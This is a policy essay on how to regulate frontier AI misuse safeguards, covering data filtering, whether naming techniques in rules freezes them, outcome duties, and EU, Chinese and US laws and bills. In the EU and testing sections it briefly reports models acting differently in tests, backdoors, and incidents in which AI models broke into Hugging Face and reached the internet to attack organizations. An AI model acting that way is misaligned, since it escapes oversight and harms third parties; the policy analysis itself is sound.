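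Mistakes in filtering are hard to fix after training. The *Deep Ignorance* filter took only a day and a half to run on 80 chips, but a developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something has to train the model again. By contrast, Anthropic replaced a classifier on Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A filtering rule can therefore apply only to future models, and somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous before anyone can test what the model can do. If the model is open-weight, the old copies remain in circulation even after the developer retrains it.

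The loss of useful science looks modest so far. Anthropic found that aggressive filtering mostly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed material, but that a moderate threshold avoided any significant loss. But these tests only covered small or medium-sized models answering exam questions. A virologist working at the edge of the field might notice gaps that an exam doesn't cover. If the filtered model were open-weight, everyone would have the same gaps, with no unfiltered version available to vetted users.

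Filtering also raises a political objection. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods can be used to suppress specific information. Users who get a refusal at least know that the model is withholding something, while users of a filtered model may never learn that a subject is missing. A government that requires filters for pathogens could later add other topics. This is a reason to define the filtered subject narrowly in law and publish the definition, but it doesn't seem to me decisive against filtering out weapons material, since governments that want to censor models can already require filtering.

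Verification is probably the hardest problem. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, for competitive and copyright reasons. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering worked.

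An inspector with access to the data could check the filter, but would have to search an enormous collection for whatever it had missed. Testing the finished model is easier. A low score on dangerous questions doesn't prove the knowledge is missing, because the model may be withholding answers it could give. The inspector could also fine-tune the model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Knowledge that returns within a few dozen steps was already in the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering could support a safety case that it lacks an ability, which would be useful for hosted models too.

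Such a test shows whether the knowledge is missing, but not how much the filter contributed. Measuring that requires training a second model without the filter, as Moonshot and Anthropic did. A regulator could ask for this comparison on a pair of small models, although the effect of filtering changes with model size.

Mandating data filtering could lock in a fragile method or spread a durable one, depending partly on the harm. For biological weapons and open-weight models, filtering is the most durable safeguard demonstrated so far, and requiring it would improve on refusals alone. For hacking, the same requirement might add a lot of paperwork and still leave a model that solves 81% of the tasks.

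Whether a mandate locks in a fragile defense also depends on its wording. Suppose a regulator had read *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and required developers to remove dangerous documents from their training data. Within six months, Rathi and Radford had shown that filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. One of their two versions leaves the dangerous words in the data as context but never trains the model to predict them, so it would violate the rule under a strict reading.

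Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach that such a rule would forbid. The developer trains a model on the dangerous material, confines what it learns from that material to a small set of parameters, and deletes those parameters before release. A single training run can produce a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This approach may be worse than filtering, but developers would have little reason to find out if the law required them to remove the text from the training data. A duty to keep specified knowledge out of the released weights would allow all of these methods, and an inspector could check compliance with the same fine-tuning test.

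## Whether naming a technique in a rule freezes it

The lock-in argument also claims that a rule keeps a technique in use and slows its replacement. Hypothetical rules can show how this might happen, but whether it does depends on what firms and regulators do once a rule exists. Evidence from other fields and from China mostly supports a narrower version of the claim, in which regulators often revise the techniques they name, though sometimes very slowly, but inspectors tend to keep measuring the same things.

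### How a rule could keep a method in use

One way a rule can freeze a technique is by influencing how developers assign staff. A manager who knows that an auditor will count refusals has a good reason to assign the developer's limited number of safety researchers to work on refusals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test results would fit this pattern, though they have other explanations. Schuett and colleagues argue more generally that specific rules give firms little incentive to find new ways of complying and can encourage them to tick boxes.

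A named method can also protect a firm from liability. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an expected loss of $20 million. A better classifier would cost $5 million and halve that chance, saving $10 million in expected damages, so the developer would buy it. If courts treated use of the named method as a complete defense, the expected loss would already be zero and the classifier would save the developer nothing.

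American courts generally don't go that far. They treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the firm negligent. Even partial protection can change the firm's decision, though. If following the rule cut expected damages by 60%, the classifier would save only $4 million, less than it costs.

Critics most often argue that naming a technique in a rule freezes it because rules are slow to amend. China's requirements for chatbots took just over two years to go from first draft to a national standard in force. Anthropic replaced its first published classifier design in about half that time. Schuett and colleagues expect legislatures to be slowest, but note that standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree.

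Finally, companies that profit from a method may defend it. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how producers of high-sulfur coal joined environmentalists in supporting a rule that required new American power plants to clean their smoke. Many plants could otherwise have cut pollution more cheaply by switching to low-sulfur coal from other regions. There is no clear example in AI yet, but a company that sells classifiers would have reason to support a rule that required them. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry can also dominate standards bodies.

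### When a floor becomes a ceiling

The main objection to this is that a required minimum still allows developers to do more. A developer that has to train its model to refuse can also add classifiers, filter its data and vet its customers.

This is a good objection to the claim that any mandate causes lock-in, but it is weaker where the better method replaces the required one instead of adding to it. Anthropic's newest classifier design costs about 3.5% as much to run as its first. If a rule required the first design, a developer using the new one would have to run both, at about 103.5% of the original cost. The new design would lose its main advantage, and the developer would have little reason to build it.

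A minimum requirement can also limit safety when a safer system scores worse on the required test. Safe completions and crude data filtering could both lower a model's score on a refusal test like the Chinese one. The developer would then have to choose between passing the test and using the method it thought safer, even though the rule never mentioned that method.

The liability example shows a third possibility, in which developers are allowed to add extra safeguards but no longer gain financially from doing so. This probably matters most for companies that were going to do the minimum anyway. A mandate could still be an improvement for those that would otherwise have released a model with no safeguards, because weak refusals are safer than none. The harm from lock-in therefore has to be weighed against the benefit of making the least safe models safer.

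### Passwords, power plants and seat belts

Password rules are probably the best example of a security technique that outlived the evidence for it. In 2004, NIST published SP 800-63, an electronic authentication guideline for US federal agencies that estimated a password's strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The guideline gave a user's eight-character password 18 bits, plus six more if the system required capitals and non-alphabetic characters. By that estimate, the requirement made a password 64 times (2^6) harder to guess.

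But people satisfy such rules in predictable ways, for example by capitalizing the first letter and putting a "1" at the end. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues tested the estimate on large sets of leaked passwords and found it a poor guide to how well passwords resisted attack. Many organizations also made users change their passwords every few months. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given a user's previous password, they could guess the next one offline within seconds for 41% of passwords, and in about five online guesses for 17% of accounts.

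NIST took 13 years to reverse its advice, telling organizations in 2017 that they should not impose composition rules or routine expiry. It took 21 years to forbid composition rules for those who follow its guideline, by changing "should not" to "shall not" in the 2025 revision. The payment card industry's 2022 security standard still required passwords to mix letters and numbers. Where a password was the only protection, companies also had to change it every 90 days or continuously assess the account's security.

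This supports the lock-in premise, but it doesn't show that specific rules are always a mistake. The 2025 revision still specifies a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and it requires a check against a list of common or compromised passwords. NIST fixed the problem by replacing bad details with better ones. Companies were free all along to add a second form of authentication, and many did.

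In the power-plant case, innovation continued under the mandate but went in a different direction. From 1979, a federal standard required new coal plants to remove 70% to 90% of their sulfur dioxide, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. The standard set only a percentage, but in practice plants met it with *scrubbers*, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke, so it resembles a test that favors one technique. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments instead capped total emissions and let plants trade permits to pollute.

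The economist David Popp compared patents with data from individual power plants in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003). Patents for scrubbers peaked before permit trading began, so the older rule hadn't stopped invention. But the inventions patented earlier mostly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while those patented after 1990 also helped them remove more pollution.

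The incentives explain why. A plant that would emit 100,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without a scrubber emits 10,000 tons with 90% removal and 5,000 with 95%. That improvement saves the owner $750,000 a year if permits cost $150 a ton, but nothing under a rule that requires only 90%. By analogy, a rule that required classifiers might lead to much cheaper classifiers that are no harder to defeat. But Congress gave plants a choice of method and put a price on every ton at the same time, so Popp's results can't show how much the choice would have achieved without the price.

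Naming a technique in a rule can also work well, as it did with seat belts. Federal rules required them in new American cars from 1968. According to the US road safety agency, a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%, and belts saved roughly 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Most of the benefit came only after states began requiring people to wear them, since only about 14% of Americans wore them in the early 1980s. The belt rule also didn't stop airbags from spreading, and regulators later required them.

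Seat belts seem to differ from passwords because no one is adapting to defeat them, so a belt that protected people in 1968 still protects them now. Crashes are also common enough for researchers to measure the benefit, and refusal training has neither advantage. The encryption requirements in the European Code are probably the AI measures most like seat belts, since they are mature and have known strength, although they also face human attackers.

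### The case for leaving AI safeguards abstract

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest argument against naming AI techniques in rules now. They consider how specific rules should be for each of nine safety practices, and conclude that rules about what developers report to governments can already be quite specific, because the useful categories of information are fairly clear. They place security rules in the middle, and argue that rules on preventing misuse and controlling training data should stay abstract, because the best techniques will probably change and nobody fully understands which data are dangerous.

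They apply this even to voluntary standards. For misuse, a standards body should specify an objective, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks, and leave the techniques to developers. As good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, the rules should become more specific. The paper rests this approach on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
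3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
7. Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the rules require.

The assumptions about changing risks and new practices have held up well. Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test more than doubled in one generation, even with data filtering. The paper's example of how techniques change also turned out to support its argument. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that work on refusals had relied on training with people's preferences, but that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better. One of the papers they cited introduced circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues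 found easy to undo a year later. A regulator who had required circuit breaking instead of refusal training would have chosen another fragile defense, at least for open-weight models.

It's less clear that frontier developers are best placed to innovate. Anthropic developed the best-documented classifiers, but O'Brien and colleagues worked outside the leading developers, and members of the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the protein-model study. Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach could make sense if others can innovate about as well. That may already be true of data filtering on smaller models, though outsiders can't easily test a method on the largest ones.

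They accept that misaligned incentives could justify either approach. Companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may need specific rules, but they may also game those rules. Their solution is close oversight, and its most important assumption is that regulators can judge company practices. The British institute's testing of Fable 5 is some evidence that they can, while the American center's recent troubles are evidence against it. Where regulators can't judge a safety argument, an abstract rule may achieve very little, while even an untrained inspector can check whether a company runs a classifier.

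The assumption about uncertainty fits large companies best. The companies the paper names, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, can pay lawyers to work out what "adequate" means, but a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model probably can't. This is a weak objection to the proposal, because Schuett and colleagues would apply the rule only to frontier developers. Another rule would have to cover everyone else.

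The paper also gives a counterexample to its expectation that rules should get more specific over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent serious accidents and had become burdensome. Those regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with much less knowledge, so starting with principles and adding detail later may suit them better.

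The assumptions make a good case for not naming a misuse technique in law yet. They don't show how much damage naming one would do, because the paper reasons from general features of rules and doesn't measure whether AI developers subject to a specific rule innovate less.

### What commenters asked NIST for

Commenters on NIST's misuse guidelines often wanted more detail, but mostly about scope and procedure. In comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, five GovAI researchers, including Schuett, asked the institute to clarify which models the guidelines covered. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the relevant size and type, most of which posed little serious risk. They suggested explicitly including, for example, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but leaving some ambiguity because nobody knew exactly which models were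 dangerous.

The researchers also proposed process duties for developers of the most capable models, who would have to adopt a safety framework and prepare a safety case before release. They wanted thresholds based on a model's capabilities and the mitigations adequate for them, rather than on estimates of the probability and severity of harm. On techniques, they suggested adding data auditing to the list of example safeguards, none of which would become compulsory.

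The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, commented on the second draft. It asked the institute to encourage developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists, when studying threats and testing models. It also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each recommended document, because vague documentation can easily fail to help anyone. CDT came closer to requesting a kind of technique when it discussed monitoring users. It wanted all developers to adopt robust monitoring methods that protect privacy, and pointed to tools that show a developer only anonymized, aggregated prompts. It didn't ask for a specific tool, and its comments don't discuss refusals, classifiers or data filtering.

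The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reports that it sent a detailed response in September 2024 and that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the January 2025 draft. The institute had published the first draft only six months earlier. So a standards agency can revise a document quickly when it has staff and political support, but the lack of a final version almost two years later suggests that it can't always count on having either.

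### Four versions of the Chinese requirements

China offers a more direct test because its standards committee, TC260, published four versions of its safety requirements for generative AI in 18 months. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). A technical document followed in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final standard in April 2025. If naming a technique freezes it, the same techniques should appear in all four versions, with equally firm wording.

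| | October 2023 | February 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Required, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual sampling | Same | Required; the methods are examples | Same as May 2024 |
| Screening user input | Required; no method named | Required, using keywords, classifiers and other means | Same as February 2024 | Same as February 2024 |
| Fixing problems found in use | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | "Other methods" allowed again | Same as May 2024 |
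| Refusal test | At least 95% of forbidden questions, at most 5% of permitted ones | Same | Same figures, in a reference appendix | Same as May 2024 |
| Output free of listed risks | At least 90% | Same | Same figure, in the reference appendix | Same figure, in the main text |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, required | Same size, recommended; weekly updates | Same size, in the reference appendix; weekly updates | Same as May 2024 |
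| Different measures with the same safety effect | Company must explain and prove them | Same | No such clause | No such clause |

The wording on techniques did change, though not always in the same direction. In May 2024 the committee loosened the rule on data filtering by saying that the methods "include but are not limited to" those listed. It tightened the rule on screening users' input by naming keywords and classifiers, though it allowed other means. The February 2024 text from the Standardization Administration of China came closest to requiring specific techniques and nothing else. Companies that found a safety problem had to improve the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no mention of other methods. CSET's translation of the May version mentions other methods again, though the difference may be partly a matter of translation.

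The committee also responded to new threats. In February 2024, its examples of malicious input came mostly from ordinary computer security, such as flooding a service with traffic. In May it added adversarial attacks. The final standard requires companies to check models regularly for *backdoors* (hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input) and lists fine-tuning and unlearning as possible remedies. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a regulator stops learning once it publishes a list of techniques.

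The numerical requirements barely changed across the four versions, which all have the same refusal rates, the same 90% figure, the same minimum size for the keyword library and the same checks on training data. At least 96% of a manually checked sample of 4,000 items must be free of the listed risks, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked with the help of software. A model can still pass the refusal test if it answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions.

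The test could become harder even if the pass mark stayed at 95%, because since February 2024 the committee has expected companies to update the forbidden questions at least monthly. But none of the versions includes an instruction to keep attacking a model that refuses. Anthropic's first classifier results and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering were already public when the standard took effect in November 2025. A company could use either method, but resisting a determined attacker would not improve its result in the refusal test.

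The list of harms hardly changed either. Every version has 31 risks in the same five groups. In February 2024, the Standardization Administration of China also told providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no threshold and named no safeguard. That instruction was gone by May, possibly because the committee planned to deal with those risks elsewhere. So the standard became more up to date on attacks against AI systems but covered less of the misuse that most worries critics of technique mandates.

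The missing clause on alternative measures could matter more than it seems. In the first two versions, it let a company depart from the text if the company explained its own measure and proved that it had the same safety effect. The committee may have thought the clause unnecessary after making the filtering methods optional and moving most of the figures to an appendix. But the appendix then grew from four pages to about 25 in CSET's translations, with expected results for each item. A company with an unusual but effective safeguard therefore has more freedom under the main text but a less obvious way to get credit for it in the assessment.

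Keyword libraries come closest to the lock-in that critics predict. Every revision kept them, and the final standard added a new use for them, reviewing the output of models that run on users' own devices. They need little computing power, which may be a good reason for both decisions. Only a comparison with companies outside the standard could show that the rule, rather than this efficiency, keeps the libraries in use.

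The next change may come through a new test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models, partly over concerns about data leaks and false answers. If the benchmark includes sustained attempts to get past a model's safeguards, companies will have a reason to improve robustness even if the standard's list of techniques stays the same, but if it mainly reuses fixed questions, they will have another score to optimize.

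## Whether outcome duties leave developers unaccountable

If a rule doesn't name a technique, the obvious alternative is to hold developers to a result. Defenders of specific rules object that nobody can check the result until someone has been harmed, which leaves developers to judge themselves. Other fields have had similar failures. In two of the best-known cases, though, the checking was a bigger failure than the wording of the rules, and lawmakers can improve checking without naming a technique.

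### Why a firm may neglect an outcome duty

An outcome duty could work without monitoring if firms were afraid enough of the penalties. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares making firms pay for the harm they cause with telling them in advance how to behave. Firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks, which favors liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, since courts get involved only when something goes wrong. But it deters poorly if a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it may never face a lawsuit.

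Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion. A new safeguard would cost $200 million and halve that chance. It would save the public $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million in expected damages. If investigators had a one-in-four chance of tracing the disaster to this model, the saving would fall to $12.5 million. Tracing would be especially hard for an open-weight model, because an attacker can run it privately and keep no logs.

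The developer knows more about its system than officials do, which is a good reason not to let officials choose the safeguard. But the developer also knows which attacks its testers found and which warnings it ignored, and an official judging the result may see only what the developer chooses to show.

Vague words in an outcome duty, such as "acceptable" and "reasonable", get a firm meaning only when a regulator or court applies them to a case, and rare disasters produce few cases. Until a case settles the meaning, a careless developer can adopt whichever reading suits it. A regulator can replace the vague word with a test, but then firms have a reason to design their systems to pass the test rather than to be safe.

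### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on January 1, 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could propose "alternative solutions", which officials would assess using approved documents, tests and expert advice. The government hoped this would encourage innovation.

It did, but some of the new houses rotted. From the mid-1990s, buyers took to Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fiber cement. Many had no drainage gap behind the skin, so rain that got in was trapped, and from 1995 builders often framed them in untreated timber. In 2009, the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed and that fixing them would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 each.

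Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, led an official investigation, and Laxon published excerpts from its report in the *New Zealand Herald*. The investigators found that the official documents on durability and keeping water out contained no quantitative guidance, and that the national regulator had too few staff and too little authority. Local inspectors often accepted appraisals of cladding products without further checks, even though many of those appraisals relied heavily on the manufacturers' claims.

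Liability didn't make up for the weak inspection. Some builders and developers dissolved their companies after finishing a project, leaving owners no company to sue. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that local councils ended up with most of the cost, because they had approved the buildings and still existed. In March 2010, 17 years after the code took effect, the Court of Appeal ruled that councils owed a duty of care even to owners who didn't live in their buildings. The government then agreed to pay a quarter of eligible repair costs if the council paid another quarter, so taxpayers covered losses that builders had caused.

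The designers of the 1991 reform partly foresaw this and proposed a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses. It never took effect, but Hunn's team thought it would have solved much of the accountability problem. A guarantee would have ensured that money was available even after a builder disappeared. Compulsory insurance could do the same for AI developers, although no insurer could easily cover a $200 billion disaster.

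A 2009 government review found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the building code, while builders thought the council was. The same confusion could easily arise with AI when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third hosts it for customers. Each could reasonably claim to have relied on the others, so an outcome duty has to specify who must meet it.

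A writer in Building Today, a trade magazine, argues that not one leaky building complied with the performance-based code. On that view, the duty was sound but nobody enforced it. This seems mostly right, but it understates the problem with the code's wording, because inspectors will struggle to enforce a requirement when nobody has told them how to measure it.

Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, offers a further explanation. Under the old rules, building methods changed slowly, and the industry learned by trial and error which ones worked. The new code allowed much larger changes, but no new institution took over collecting that knowledge. AI developers are in a similar position if each learns about failed safeguards mostly from its own incidents.

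The political scientist Peter May, who wrote about the leaky buildings in 2003, also saw the episode as a failure to match flexibility with accountability. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May 2007) found accountability shortfalls in fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. Some of those regimes regulated firms' internal systems rather than their results, so process duties can also leave firms unaccountable.

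The reform may have been worth its cost. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Layton's rough estimate of a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which fairly modest productivity gains in the industry could have offset. New Zealand's 2004 law kept a performance-based code, though a more conservative one, and required councils to prove their competence before they could approve buildings. This defense relies on the harm being spread over thousands of houses that people can repair, so it works much less well for a catastrophe that might happen once.

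### Diesel cars built for the test

Volkswagen had a much clearer duty. American rules limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit per mile, and regulators could measure them in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars with software that recognized the test from signs such as steering wheel position. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

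Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examine the case in *The Law of the Test* (2017). They compare the companies to schools that teach to the test, since a performance standard rewards firms for whatever the test measures. Other diesel manufacturers had exploited this before Volkswagen. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled government claims that their engines met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the highway.

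Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to the much larger cost of buying back and repairing cars. The duty probably failed to deter Volkswagen because the people responsible didn't expect to be caught. Inability to pay doesn't explain the failure, since the company could afford these costs.

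Here the checking failed. The limit was measurable, and the law already banned software that switched off emission controls outside the test. A technique mandate would hardly have helped, because the cars had emission-control equipment and the software made less use of it on the road. However, the test was predictable, and a published, unchanging procedure is arguably part of the rule's form. From 2017, the European Union added tests on real roads, which are harder for software to detect.

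An AI developer could cheat in much the same way by applying stricter safeguards to accounts it knows belong to inspectors. A model may also behave differently in tests even if nobody planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Inspectors therefore have good reason to test the service that customers use, ideally through accounts the developer can't identify.

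A testing team can attack a model thousands of times before its release, which gives AI regulators an advantage over building inspectors, who can't wait ten years to see whether a wall rots. The reply's first premise, that an outcome duty needs an observable outcome, is therefore less damaging than it looks, because a regulator doesn't have to observe a catastrophe if it can observe a reasonably good substitute. In the diesel case, though, firms learned to satisfy the substitute alone.

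### What European officials can do

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over developers than any American law now in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

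The Code of Practice requires "sufficiently" robust safeguards, but the developer still makes the first judgment of what is sufficient, because each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. CSET (2025) points out that companies must set those criteria in advance, so they can't quietly accept more risk just before a release. The public sees little of this, however, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, such as when a model could pose more risk than others already on the market.

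The European Commission can overrule a company's judgment only if it has people who can tell when the company is wrong. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Commission's safety chapter asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI developments. A few well-chosen experts could make a large difference, since the drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to few companies.

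The first major test of these powers concerns incidents in which no customer misused a model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

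The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks properly. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, the Commission may have little power over a developer's most capable models until the developer releases them.

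So far, this supports the reply only in part. The Commission learned of the incidents after the harm had occurred, largely because the companies disclosed them, and five months later it hadn't opened a formal case. But the Act doesn't require it to wait for a disaster before evaluating a released model and finding the safeguards inadequate.

### State laws that rely on published frameworks

California and New York require less of developers than the EU does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this partly to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and state legislators shifted their focus from liability towards transparency.

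California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

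No official has to approve the framework, so a developer can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. Because a developer that promises a great deal and falls short may have to pay a penalty, the law gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Publication partly offsets this, since journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks and embarrass the developer whose framework is weakest.

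New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have imposed an outcome duty by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, relies on published frameworks, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

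These sums are tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine could still hurt a company indirectly, because a court finding that it broke its safety promises would help anyone who later sued it.

The reports may also come too late to warn anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the two state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An early federal draft did not require harm. Under the state laws, if someone jailbroke a model and got real help with a weapon but never built it, the developer might not have to tell the state. Near misses like this are the best chance to learn how dangerous a model is before a catastrophe.

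The complaint that developers judge themselves fits both state laws well, but these laws impose process duties, not outcome duties. Developers avoid outside judgment because no official has to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. A law that imposed a different kind of duty could also lack that requirement.

Other governments have favored similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. That approach now faces more opposition in Washington. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that transparency would not be enough without binding government standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

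### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

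The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July with support from both parties, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's formal backing. The new version relies on independent verification organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers would therefore need standards from elsewhere, and a developer might look for the verifier with the easiest ones.

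Supporters see competition among verifiers as a strength. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that freezing perfect rules in place won't work and that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. New Zealand's experience suggests some caution. Its 1991 law let private certifiers compete with councils to approve buildings, and Layton reports that no private organization held accreditation under the stricter system that followed. A certifier competing for customers has an incentive to approve their work unless a bad approval would cost it more than losing a customer.

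Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would also use independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The outline also proposes civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,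 2026).

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at incidents like the summer's break-ins. A model that helps a terrorist on request may not be taking an "unintended action", so liability for the worst cases of misuse might still depend on ordinary negligence law. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

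| | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges the safeguards | When | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission has enforcement powers | Developer first; Commission can overrule it | Developer before release; Commission afterwards | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
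| New York RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Developer | Before release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verifiers; government can step in | No general licensing before release | Government block on dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill introduced December 3 | Independent verifiers and the regulator | Before release | No release without approval |
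| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Before internal or external deployment | Government block, civil penalties and liability |

The reply's third premise, that nobody can enforce an outcome duty before harm occurs, is thus a fair criticism of current US laws but wrong about outcome duties in general. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would judge a model against government standards before anyone used it, and those standards could specify results without naming refusal training or any other technique.

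### Approval before release

Prior approval requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before earning anything from it, whereas under a liability rule somebody else has to show that the developer's carelessness caused a disaster. With prior approval, the regulator doesn't have to collect damages from a bankrupt company or trace an attack back to a particular model. For open-weight models, approval is also the regulator's last real chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are released.

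American drug regulation developed this way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how a company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object. Congress did not extend this to 180 days or require evidence that drugs worked until after another drug disaster, which happened mainly abroad.

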